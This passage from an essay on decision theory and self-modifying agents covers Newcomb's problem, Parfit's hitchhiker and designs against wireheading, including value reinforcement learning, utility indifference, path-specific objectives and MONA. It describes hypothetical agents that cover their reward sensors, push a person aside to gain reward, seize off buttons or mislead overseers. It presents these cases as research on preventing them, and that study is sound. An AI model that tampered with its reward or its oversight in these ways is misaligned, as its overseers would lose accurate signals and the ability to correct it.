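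If this argument is correct, it removes an unrealistic assumption, but a long-run average error of zero is little reassurance about a machine that can rewrite itself. Suppose the error is \$2 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero in all others. Over 10,000 rounds, only 100 have errors and the average is 2 cents, but a single permanent modification made in one of those 100 rounds could end the agent's good behaviour. The argument still allows each modification to force only one response, and it requires parent and successor to share a single system of probabilities. It remains an open question whether the argument extends to a successor with its own inductor, which is what most people would mean by a new reasoner.

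In *Coherent Care*, Demski says he is still deciding what his next tiling theorem should be. One drawback of UDT, he writes, is that the agent needs a prior, and it is unclear what a realistic agent's prior should contain. This is especially awkward if a person and an AI describe the world in different terms. According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, he has since prioritised a model closer to what happens at AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when one should trust the other.

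### Is the obstacle specific to consequentialists?

The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't involve utilities or outcomes, and the ship's argument would fail for almost any other goal. Suppose a machine has no goals in the ordinary sense but follows a rule against lying. It says a sentence only when it can prove that the sentence is not a lie, and it tries to build a successor that does the same. If we replace $b\to G$ with "this sentence is not a lie", the machine needs to prove that whatever $T$ proves about lies is true, and Löb's theorem prevents this in the same way. Even a program that only did mathematics could not prove that every theorem of an identical program was true.

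Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle for any agent that acts only on proof and relies on a reasoner as strong as itself. A consequentialist that accepts good odds instead of proof avoids this obstacle, but it still needs a reason to think its successor will choose well. Because consequentialists choose actions by forecasting results, most will probably need successors that reason.

Some rules avoid the problem. If a machine must never send power to a certain motor, the parent can check that the successor's program has no instruction that does so, or build the successor without the wire. Either way, the parent doesn't have to trust any of the successor's conclusions. But this works only for rules that the parent can check without forecasting. A rule against causing anyone's death requires the successor to work out which actions might kill someone, so the parent has to trust its reasoning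 again. A forbidden-consequences policy is easier to pass on if it bans particular actions, but such a ban can miss other ways of causing the same result.

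## When would a consequentialist do better by becoming something else?

Even an agent that trusted its successor completely might prefer one that decides differently. If others can predict how an agent will choose, its way of choosing affects how they treat it, so another way of choosing may serve the same goals better. The theorem about realistic agents excludes this possibility by assumption.

### Newcomb's problem

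The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains \$1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already forecast its choice, and put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to leave box A behind. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor that has been right 99% of the time. The average winnings are then

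$$\text{box B only:}\quad 0.99\times1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times0=990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes:}\quad 0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$$

The predictor doesn't have to be this good. Agents that take one box do better on average whenever its accuracy is above 50.05%.

Decision theorists still disagree about what the agent should do because they interpret $P(o\mid a)$ in the expected-utility formula differently. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the world. Taking only box B would be strong evidence that it is full, so on this theory the agent should take only box B. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If $q$ is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q+1{,}000$. On this theory the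 agent should therefore take both boxes, which is worth \$1,000 more whatever $q$ is.

### The causal agent that rewrites itself

Suppose a machine that follows causal decision theory learns at 6 a.m. that the predictor will examine it at 7 and offer it the boxes at 8. If it doesn't change itself, it will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably foresee this, so it expects \$11,000. If it instead installs a procedure that takes only box B, the predictor will probably find that procedure at 7 and fill the box, so it expects \$990,000. Because the rewrite would probably cause the predictor to put the million in the box, causal decision theory itself recommends the rewrite.

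So the machine's way of deciding is not reflectively stable. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls this reflective inconsistency. But the machine's goal doesn't change. It wants money at both 6 and 8, and it uses current-goal evaluation to choose the rewrite. An agent could avoid the inconsistency by valuing causal reasoning for its own sake above any prize, but Yudkowsky considers this kind of consistency trivial.

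A correlation between choices and good outcomes isn't enough to produce this effect. In another well-known puzzle, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but a causal agent would not bind itself to give up smoking, because that would not remove the lesion. Binding itself can help with the predictor, because the predictor responds to how the agent decides.

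Evidential agents also have reason to rewrite themselves, though in different problems. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and subjects who drank it later receive \$1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives \$1,000. In past trials, 90% of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an evidential agent chooses chocolate, since it expects \$900,000 if it eats chocolate and \$101,000 if it eats vanilla. Before drinking, its choice is no evidence about which soda it will get, so it would prefer to bind itself to vanilla, with an expected \$501,000, than to chocolate, with an expected \$500,000.

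Causal decision theorists have a reply to this. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that if a good predictor richly rewards irrational people, they will be rich, but that does not make them rational. James Joyce imagined a conversation between Rachel, who takes the \$1,000, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel envies Irene's options and admits that she would be better off if she were like Irene, but she doesn't approve of Irene's choice. Rachel knows she is the type who takes the money, so she never had a chance of the million, and \$1,000 was the most she could get.

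The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that anyone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. But he points out that this turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. The value of committing therefore does not settle what an agent should do if it still has a decision to make.

These replies may be right about rational choice, but they don't show that causal decision theory tiles. Rachel would still rewrite herself at 6 a.m. if she could. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce and Simon Burgess accept this result and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think a correct theory of rationality should endorse its own use.

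### Predictions made before the rewrite

The machine's new procedure will take one box if the prediction came after the rewrite and both boxes if it came before. Suppose a different predictor examined the machine on Sunday, and the machine could not rewrite itself until Monday. By causal reasoning, nothing the machine does on Monday can affect what the Sunday predictor put in box B. A rule to take one box from this predictor would cost \$1,000 and gain nothing, so the machine leaves that rule out. It takes both boxes, and box B is empty if the predictor foresaw this.

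*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that this pattern is general. A causal agent that rewrites itself at time $t$ will choose a procedure that always does whatever would have looked best by causal reasoning at time $t$. In the paper's example, an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because its copy will then cooperate too and it will get 2. If its first chance comes after the copying, it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. Defecting then looks better whatever the copy does, so both defect and each gets 1.

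This could be a serious weakness in a machine, because anyone with its original source code could exploit it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has the code of a wealthy trading program. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program \$150 million each unless the program pays \$100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

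The program would do best to be the kind of agent that never pays, since the researcher would then leave it alone. But the researcher is studying the old code, and the program, reasoning causally, concludes that its choice now can't affect what the researcher finds there. If the virus is coming anyway, promising never to pay raises the program's loss from \$100 million to \$150 million. The program therefore doesn't promise, the researcher works this out from the code, and the blackmail succeeds. In some models of the case, the program would even pay \$49 million to stop someone from installing the promise.

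An agent may never get the chance to rewrite itself early enough. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. At any point in the agent's life, causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

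Some people see no reason to design an agent around a predictor as odd as Newcomb's. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more ordinary case, which Yudkowsky quotes. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and a stranger drives up. The man promises a large reward if the stranger takes him home. But he can't lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. The stranger can tell that the man will break his promise, and drives away.

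Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a similar case. The driver wants \$1,000 on arrival and detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing \$1,000,000. A traveller who would pay has an expected loss of $0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990$ dollars. One who would not pay has an expected loss of \$990,000. Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they reach the city, because the ride is over and paying would only lose them money. So both would want to rewrite themselves before they met the driver.

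The driver wants the money and tries to work out who will hand it over, so she is not rewarding irrationality. Similar situations may be common for machines, since their programmers know a lot about how they work. If what matters is reputation, however, a causal agent needs no rewriting, because it will pay this driver if doing so causes enough future drivers to trust it.

Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to examine the theory that each person's ultimate aim should be for his own life to go as well as possible. On that theory, the stranded man should make himself trustworthy. If he could do this only if he stopped believing the theory, then by its own standard he should stop believing it. Parfit called theories like this self-effacing.

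Parfit did not think this refuted the theory. It gives people an aim, but does not require them to be people who never accept a loss. If that disposition leaves a man in the desert, the theory itself implies that he should get rid of it. Parfit also argued that whether a theory is the best one does not depend on the effects of believing it. He imagined Satan making belief in the best theory of rationality have bad effects by that theory's own standard. Satan could change the effects of the belief but not which theory was best, so rejecting the theory because of those effects would be an appeal to consequences.

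Parfit defends the theory's truth, but an agent can have a true theory of rationality and still give its successor a different one. A designer who wants to predict how a machine will behave after a thousand rewrites needs to know which procedure it will install, whether or not the original was correct.

Parfit thought a theory was in trouble if everyone could follow it successfully and achieve its aims less well as a result. He believed act-consequentialism, which tells each person to do whatever has the best consequences, avoided this objection because it gives everyone the same aims. Sachs (2004), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?*, disagrees. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents must lay sandbags to save it from a flood, and each could instead stay at home and earn money for charity. If everyone stays at home, the town floods, yet each person is doing the best thing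 they can, because one extra volunteer would make no difference. If all 1,000 turn out, the town survives, yet each person is breaking the theory, because the town could spare any one of them.

Sachs expects Parfit to answer that a theory defeats itself in the relevant sense only if following it is certain to make things worse. The residents would also be following the theory if exactly 600 of them laid sandbags. That is true, but it doesn't help any resident decide whether to go. They are in the same position as the agent in the last section that pressed the red button because it expected its other self to press red too.

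### Choosing policies

In each of these cases, the agent evaluates one act at a time and treats everything else as given. A consequentialist could reply that this is the mistake, and that an agent should instead evaluate whole policies by their consequences, as in updateless decision theory. Such an agent would not need to rewrite itself.

The hitchhiker, for example, can compare "pay if I reach the city" with "refuse if I reach the city". The first policy has a far smaller expected loss, so he chooses it and keeps to it when he arrives, even though the ride is over.

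Soares and Fallenstein explain that an updateless agent must both choose policies and recognise that two copies of a procedure give the same output even when neither affects the other. An agent that chose policies by causal reasoning would still give in to the researcher with the old source code, because it would regard the old code's behaviour as independent of its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other to show it. An accurate predictor is similar, because it has worked out in advance what the agent's procedure will do. Under functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of its procedure would have the best results, counting the effects of that output wherever the procedure or a model of it runs. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore takes one box, whether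 the predictor examined it on Monday, on Sunday or at birth. The lesion does not run a model of the agent, so in that case the agent smokes.

Some of the results are hard to accept. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both full. Under functional decision theory, the agent should leave the \$1,000 even when it can see the million. Most people think this is a mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's, in which many people would pay. Leaving the \$1,000 is a loss if we judge the single act, but if we judge policies, what matters is that agents who would take the \$1,000 hardly ever see a full box B.

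The theory is also incomplete. To compare its options, the agent has to suppose that its procedure gives an output it does not give, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

Cooper and colleagues investigate a way to get similar results without a new theory. A predictor might simulate the agent, and the agent might be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs \$1,000. When the two are equally likely, taking one box is worth \$499,500 more than taking both. Any probability of being simulated above 1 in 1,001 is enough to favor taking one box, provided the agent cares about what its real counterpart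 receives.

They extend this to many cases in which nobody is running a simulation, by having the agent treat whatever depends on its policy as possibly being itself. Causal decision theory then permits the best policy. The method fails in some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy causes a sudden jump in how others behave. In those cases, no reasonable belief about which copy the agent is would always make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent.

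### Choosing rules

Moral philosophers have made a similar move from acts to rules. In *Second order consequentialism*, Nilekani (2022) argues that people should adopt and internalise the moral principles whose adoption would have the best long-run consequences. His view resembles Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism, but he doesn't assume that the best principles will be a set of rules, or that the same principles should cover every situation; people might need different ones for friends and for strangers. R. M. Hare's earlier two-level theory is also indirect, but Nilekani distinguishes more sharply between the principles people use to decide and the standard that justifies them.

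A traveller who has internalised a principle of keeping promises will pay the driver without asking what he gains by it, and so will get his ride. Residents who have internalised "turn out when the town calls for help" will save the town, but 1,000 of them will turn out when 600 would be enough, and the other 400 will lose a night's earnings for nothing. Sachs, following Donald Regan, argues that general rules cannot fully keep act-consequentialism from defeating itself, and that no theory guarantees the best results in all circumstances, even if everyone follows it perfectly.

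Choosing rules also seems to fix fewer cases than functional decision theory does. An agent that chooses its principles for what adopting them will cause has the same trouble as the causal machine with predictions made before it adopted them. A traveller who becomes trustworthy on Monday cannot change what a driver concluded about him on Sunday. To cover that case, he would have to choose his principles as though his choice also determined what the driver had predicted.

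### When the procedure itself earns the reward

A predictor can reward an agent for taking one box, and it can also reward an agent for using a particular method of choosing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligence that offers a parent two boxes, A with \$1,000 and B with \$2,000. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent takes box A specifically because A comes first in the alphabet. It can read the parent's thoughts, so taking box A to save the daughter will not work.

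A human parent might be unable to comply, but a machine could add an exception to its code so that, for one hour on a particular date, it would choose between boxes alphabetically without calculating the results. An agent that evaluates policies would make the same change, because if it kept its present procedure, it would calculate the results and the girl would die. Yudkowsky doesn't count this against maximising expected utility. He would think less of a procedure that didn't allow the change in such an emergency.

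He separates cases like this from Newcomb's problem by classifying problems according to what the outcome depends on. In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent has actually done, and no agent can outperform a causal one. In a decision-determined problem, the outcome may also depend on what the agent is going to decide, but not on how the agent reaches that decision. Newcomb's problem belongs to this class if the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version does not, because his predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to choose by tossing a coin.

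Yudkowsky then describes an agent called Gloria, who knows which outcome each decision leads to in any decision-determined problem and chooses the decision with the best outcome. No other agent can do better on these problems, so Gloria has no reason to rewrite herself for them. This is true almost by definition, as it was for realistic agents. He also argues that a causal agent who expected such problems would turn herself wholly into Gloria, but Soares and Fallenstein's later analysis shows that she would make an exception for predictions that others had already made.

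The boundary of the class is not entirely clear. Taken literally, the definition lets the outcome depend only on decisions that the agent will definitely face, which excludes the hitchhiker problem, since a hitchhiker left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser definition, under which a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, but they admit that this is hard to make precise. Suppose someone punishes anybody who does the same thing as a copy of a certain functional agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but that agent will always be punished, while others may avoid it. Demski and colleagues needed a similar fairness assumption for their theorems about trust.

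With that reservation, we can compare a causal agent that judges single acts with a functional agent that chooses policies:

| What the outcome depends on | Causal agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agent has done | Keeps its procedure | Keeps its procedure |
| Predictions made after it can rewrite itself | Rewrites itself | Keeps its procedure |
| Predictions made before it can rewrite itself | Sees no reason to change, and does badly | Keeps its procedure, and does well |
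| The procedure it uses | Rewrites itself if the stakes are high enough | Rewrites itself if the stakes are high enough |

So causal, act-by-act consequentialism does not survive self-modification when others will act on predictions about the agent that it could still change by rewriting itself. Evidential consequentialism does not survive in the soda and hitchhiker cases. Consequentialism about policies should survive in both kinds of environment if someone can work out the missing account of impossible suppositions. No version survives everywhere, because for any decision procedure there can be an environment that rewards an agent for abandoning it.

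These failures lend little support to premise 3, that an agent that changes itself stops pursuing its original ends. The causal machine gives up its way of choosing because it wants the million dollars, and its successor still wants the money and is far more likely to get it. The parent's machine ignores consequences for an hour because it cares above all that the girl lives.

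## How can an agent be built to leave some consequences out of account?

A programmer could write the one-hour exception for the parent's machine in a few lines. Premise 4 of the argument requires a standing rule, which is harder to build. The rule must keep an agent from tampering with its measure of success while the agent still weighs consequences in everything else it does. Researchers have proposed several designs for such an agent that rule out different things, and the differences are easiest to see in a single example.

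### A robot that can cover its dirt sensor

Suppose a robot looks after a room with a dirty floor. A sensor on the wall gives the robot a reward of 1 if the floor looks clean and 0 if it doesn't. The robot can sweep the floor, which carries an effort penalty of 0.3. Or it can throw a cloth over the sensor, which carries a penalty of 0.1 and makes the sensor register a clean floor.

A causal influence diagram represents a situation like this with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Here the robot's action affects both the floor and the sensor's view. The floor and the view together determine the reading, and the reading determines the reward. So there are two routes from action to reward:

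- action → floor → reading → reward
- action → sensor's view → reading → reward

A robot that maximises reward takes whichever route yields more of it. Sweeping yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and covering the sensor yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot covers the sensor.

To prevent this, its designers could forbid any of the following:

- an act, such as throwing a cloth over the sensor
- a result, such as a sensor that gives false readings
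- a causal route, so that reward gained by way of the sensor's view doesn't count
- a time horizon, so that reward arriving after the present step doesn't count

A ban on one specific act is easy to write, but the robot could still push a sofa in front of the sensor or switch off the lights. A wider ban on touching the sensor would also stop the robot from cleaning it.

They could instead give the robot a large penalty, such as 10, whenever something blocks the sensor. This would deter it from using the cloth or the sofa. But the robot would then care about the sensor's view as an end in itself, and might lock out a child who likes to hang hats on the sensor. It would also still weigh the penalty against other things, which is not enough according to premise 4.

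### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to forbid a result without listing the acts that lead to it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter wanted an agent that people could train with rewards but that would pursue outcomes in the world rather than the reward signal, as Hibbard's agents with model-based utility functions do. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it does not know.

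Someone who knows the true utility function, $u^*$, looks at the state of the world, $s$, and issues an inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent sees only the observed reward $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ represents whatever happens to the signal on the way to the agent. If the sensor works, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged, but if the agent has tampered with the sensor, $d_s$ might turn every reward into 1.

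The agent uses one set of beliefs, $B$, to predict what will happen, including the effects of any tampering. The probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$ is $B(s\mid a)$, and the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state is $B(r\mid s)$. The agent uses a second set, $C$, to judge what is valuable. The probability that $u$ is the true utility function is $C(u)$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of all the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$.

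When the agent observes $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every function that gives $s$ a different value. The probabilities of the remaining functions, scaled up to add to 1, are $C(u\mid s,r)$. An action is worth

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

This formula does not prevent wireheading on its own. Every function consistent with the observation gives $s$ the value $r$, so the formula adds up expected reward, as an ordinary reinforcement learner would.

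Suppose the room is a workshop, and the sensor is set to report 1 when the floor is as the owner wants it. The robot is 90% sure that the owner wants the floor swept, and thinks there is a 10% chance that he wants the sawdust left alone. Either way, the floor he wants is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and effort doesn't count. If the robot sweeps, it has a 0.9 probability of receiving a reward of 1, so sweeping is worth 0.9. If it covers the sensor and leaves the sawdust, it is certain to see a reward of 1. Only the function that favours sawdust gives that room a 1, so the robot would conclude that the owner wants the sawdust left alone. It values covering the sensor at 1 because doing so rigs the evidence in favour of a goal it has already met.

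Everitt and Hutter therefore limit the agent to actions that they call consistency-preserving. An action qualifies if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

To pass, an action must leave the agent thinking that it is exactly as likely to see each reward as the state is to deserve that reward. Sweeping passes, because the robot expects a reward of 1 with 90% probability and thinks there is a 90% chance that a swept floor deserves it. Covering the sensor fails, because the robot is certain of a reward that it thinks the floor has only a 10% chance of deserving. Pushing the sofa in front of the sensor also fails. So does a trick that no designer has thought of, provided the robot can predict how the trick would affect its reward. Wiping the lens passes if it is dusty and the readings are wrong.

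The rule also removes the incentive to tamper. Write $C(r\mid s,u)$ for 1 if $u$ gives $s$ the value $r$, and 0 otherwise. Then for any permitted action,

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

Averaged over the rewards it might see, the agent's belief in each utility function stays where it started. Its formula for the value of an action becomes

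$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. Sweeping is still worth 0.9, and leaving the sawdust is worth 0.1 whatever the sensor reads. The robot can still learn from a reward of 0 after sweeping that the owner wanted the sawdust, but it cannot arrange in advance to learn the more convenient answer.

Everitt and Hutter tried this in a small simulation. An agent chose among 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four reward signals: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the signal stuck at 3, the maximum. In most of the setups they tried, the consistency rule limited the new agent to the honest states.

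### What value reinforcement learning assumes

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work. They also assume that at least one action passes the test, and that the signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes. If a child hangs a hat on the sensor, the robot may learn the wrong lesson even though it did not interfere.

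The two sets of beliefs also have to agree whenever nobody has tampered with the signal, or the test would reject actions that involve no tampering. Designers might do this by finding a few states in which they are sure the signal is intact, and working backwards from the agent's predictions there to the probabilities $C(u)$. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten utility functions. Everitt and Hutter do not know how well this would work if none of the candidate functions were quite right.

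Some tampering can pass the test. If the workshop robot thought the two wishes equally likely, a sensor with its outputs reversed would show a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the same as an unaltered sensor. The robot would gain nothing by reversing the outputs, but the rule would not stop it from doing so by accident.

The problem is harder if the candidate functions include "whatever makes the sensor report 1 is good". This function agrees with every reward the agent could observe, whether or not the sensor is accurate, so no observation can rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that it might do no harm if the agent initially assigns it a very low probability. Designers could also exclude such functions, but they would need a way to tell which functions depend on the state of the sensor.

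### Indifference to a change of goals

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) introduced the idea that an agent's beliefs about value should stay the same on average, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. He showed that this has to hold under every condition, not just overall. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can do three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to choose the easier option, which has a 50% chance of being right, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

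Now suppose the agent can ask a reliable adviser, who will say that the harder option is the right one. If it asks, it will do the right thing once and get a utility of 1. So it prefers not to ask. On average, its belief in cakes would be 50% whether or not it asked. But if cakes turned out to be the harder option, asking would raise that belief to 100%, and if they turned out to be easier, asking would lower it to 0. Armstrong therefore requires that for every utility function $u$, action $a$ and fact $h$,

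$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid h,a)\big]=P(u\mid h)$$

where $P(u\mid h)$ is the agent's present probability that $u$ is correct if $h$ is true, and the left side is the probability it expects to have after taking the action.

Nobody yet knew how to build a general agent that meets this condition, so he also proposed a cruder agent that does not care whether its goals change. The idea began with off buttons. An AI that foresees someone pressing its off button has a reason to take control of the button first. One suggestion was to make the AI believe that nobody would press it, but Armstrong thought it unwise to give false beliefs to a very intelligent machine. He preferred to change its values so that it would act as though the button could not work, while still knowing that it could.

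His 2015 version applies this to new goals. An agent with utility function $u$ receives a signal to adopt another function, $v$. The signal passes through a device that almost always lets it through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Write $u\to v$ for the signal getting through, and $u\to u$ for the device blocking it. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

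plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The agent now pursues $v$. The subtracted term takes away the amount of $v$ it expects to achieve, and the added term pays it the amount of $u$ it would have expected to achieve if the device had blocked the signal.

Suppose the owner of the room may radio the sweeping robot to shelve books instead. The robot expects 8 units of utility if it keeps sweeping, or 3 from shelving if it switches. After a switch, the robot's utility calculation subtracts what it expects from shelving and adds what it would have expected from sweeping. Its expected total is then 3 − 3 + 8 = 8, the same as if it had kept sweeping, so it has no reason to jam its radio receiver. If it first made shelving so easy that it expected 20 units, its total would still be 20 − 20 + 8 = 8. It therefore has no reason to make shelving easier in advance or to provoke the signal.

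Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely for $u$ before the switch and purely for $v$ afterwards. This makes it short-sighted. A robot due to switch from sweeping to shelving tomorrow would burn the books today if that made sweeping slightly easier, because before the switch it acts as if it will sweep forever. The robot also attaches no value to the receiver and might take it apart for spare parts.

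Indifference leaves the robot free to cause or prevent a change in its goals, but gives that change no weight in its decisions. This does not block either route in the diagram of the room. If the robot's goal is a reading of "clean", it will cover the sensor whether or not it is indifferent to a change of goal. Indifference helps later, when the owner finds the cloth and tries to give the robot a better goal.

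### Cutting a causal route

The robot covers the sensor because its reward depends on what the sensor detects. Jessica Taylor suggested in 2016 that an agent could maximise a quantity while ignoring its influence on that quantity through a chosen channel. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended this to agents that act over many steps in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

Their method is for parts of the world that they call delicate, meaning that a good reward for them is hard to write and influencing them on purpose can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designer of a news app may not want to say which beliefs its users should have, but may still want the app to have no reason to change them.

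Let $Z$ be the delicate part of the world and $\bar a$ a default action, such as doing nothing. The agent scores an action $a$ by

$$U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed under the default action. The agent imagines that its action changes everything except $Z$, and works out the utility of that imaginary world. An agent can have a reason to control something only if the diagram contains a route from its action, through that thing, to its reward. This way of scoring removes every route from the action to $Z$, so the agent has no reason to control it.

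In the room, let $Z$ be the sensor's view. If the robot throws the cloth, it scores the result as if the view were still clear. With a clear view, the sensor would detect a dirty floor, so covering the sensor is worth 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Sweeping is still worth 0.7, so the robot sweeps. The robot is allowed to touch the sensor, and it has no reason to stop the child from hanging a hat on it. But once the hat is there, the sensor is covered under the default action too, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for doing nothing and only 0.7 for sweeping, and it leaves the floor dirty.

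Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show the same pattern in a toy world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path, because it scores the short path as if the person were still there. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the experimenters made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

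They consider this the right behaviour in many cases, because the agent responds to changes in its surroundings without using the person as a means to its end. The behaviour is less desirable in a room with a covered sensor.

The method also depends on the designers drawing the right diagram. If they treat only the cloth as delicate and forget the furniture, pushing the sofa in front of the sensor is worth 0.8 after a penalty of 0.2, and the robot does that instead of sweeping. A value reinforcement learner would detect that the sofa made its reward suspiciously predictable. The path-specific robot has no such test, so its designers must find every route. The robot also has to estimate what would have happened to $Z$ if it had acted differently. Beyond a single step, real-world experiments generally can't determine this, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

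Removing the incentive may not be enough to protect the delicate thing, because the agent can still change it as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this in a simulation of a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics they are shown. They treated the users' preferences as delicate and tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the service recommended articles at random. The method therefore works best for things that are easy to damage on purpose but hard to damage by accident, such as many sensors.

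Several earlier proposals fit the same pattern. One has the agent judge future states with a frozen copy of its present reward function, which amounts to treating the reward function as delicate. This applies current-goal evaluation to a reinforcement learner, so the agent ignores the higher scores that a changed reward function would give.

### Shortening the horizon

The designs so far require either that someone say what the agent must not exploit or that the agent have beliefs designers can inspect. A large neural network may not meet either condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method for such systems that limits how far ahead reward can count.

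In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later step. Under MONA, it strengthens an action only for what the action earns immediately. At step $i$, in state $s_i$, training favours the action $a$ with the highest

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an approval reward. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, sets the approval according to how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

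Suppose the robot must first fetch something from a cupboard and then use it. Fetching the cloth leads to a reward of 0.9 at the next step and fetching the broom leads to 0.7, so ordinary training teaches it to fetch the cloth. Under MONA, the next step's reward doesn't count towards the choice of object. The owner gives 0.8 for fetching the broom and 0.1 for fetching the cloth, because he can't see what use a cloth would be, so the robot learns to fetch the broom. He doesn't have to guess that the robot might use the cloth to cover the sensor.

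But if the cloth is already lying beside the sensor, the robot can cover the sensor in one step and collect the reward immediately. MONA doesn't prevent this unless the owner notices and gives the action a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, but they argue that cheating in a single step is usually easier to detect, and that designers should keep each step small enough to judge.

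A causal diagram also shows which incentives remain. Under ordinary training, a route runs from the present action through each later state to each later reward, so the agent has a reason to control all of them. Under MONA, the objective excludes later rewards, so those routes no longer give the agent that reason. It still has a reason to influence the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, for example by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

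This result concerns what training rewards, and it does not guarantee how the trained system will behave. A model might already tend to cheat before this training begins, or it might learn the first half of a trick because that half happens to earn approval for another reason.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer.

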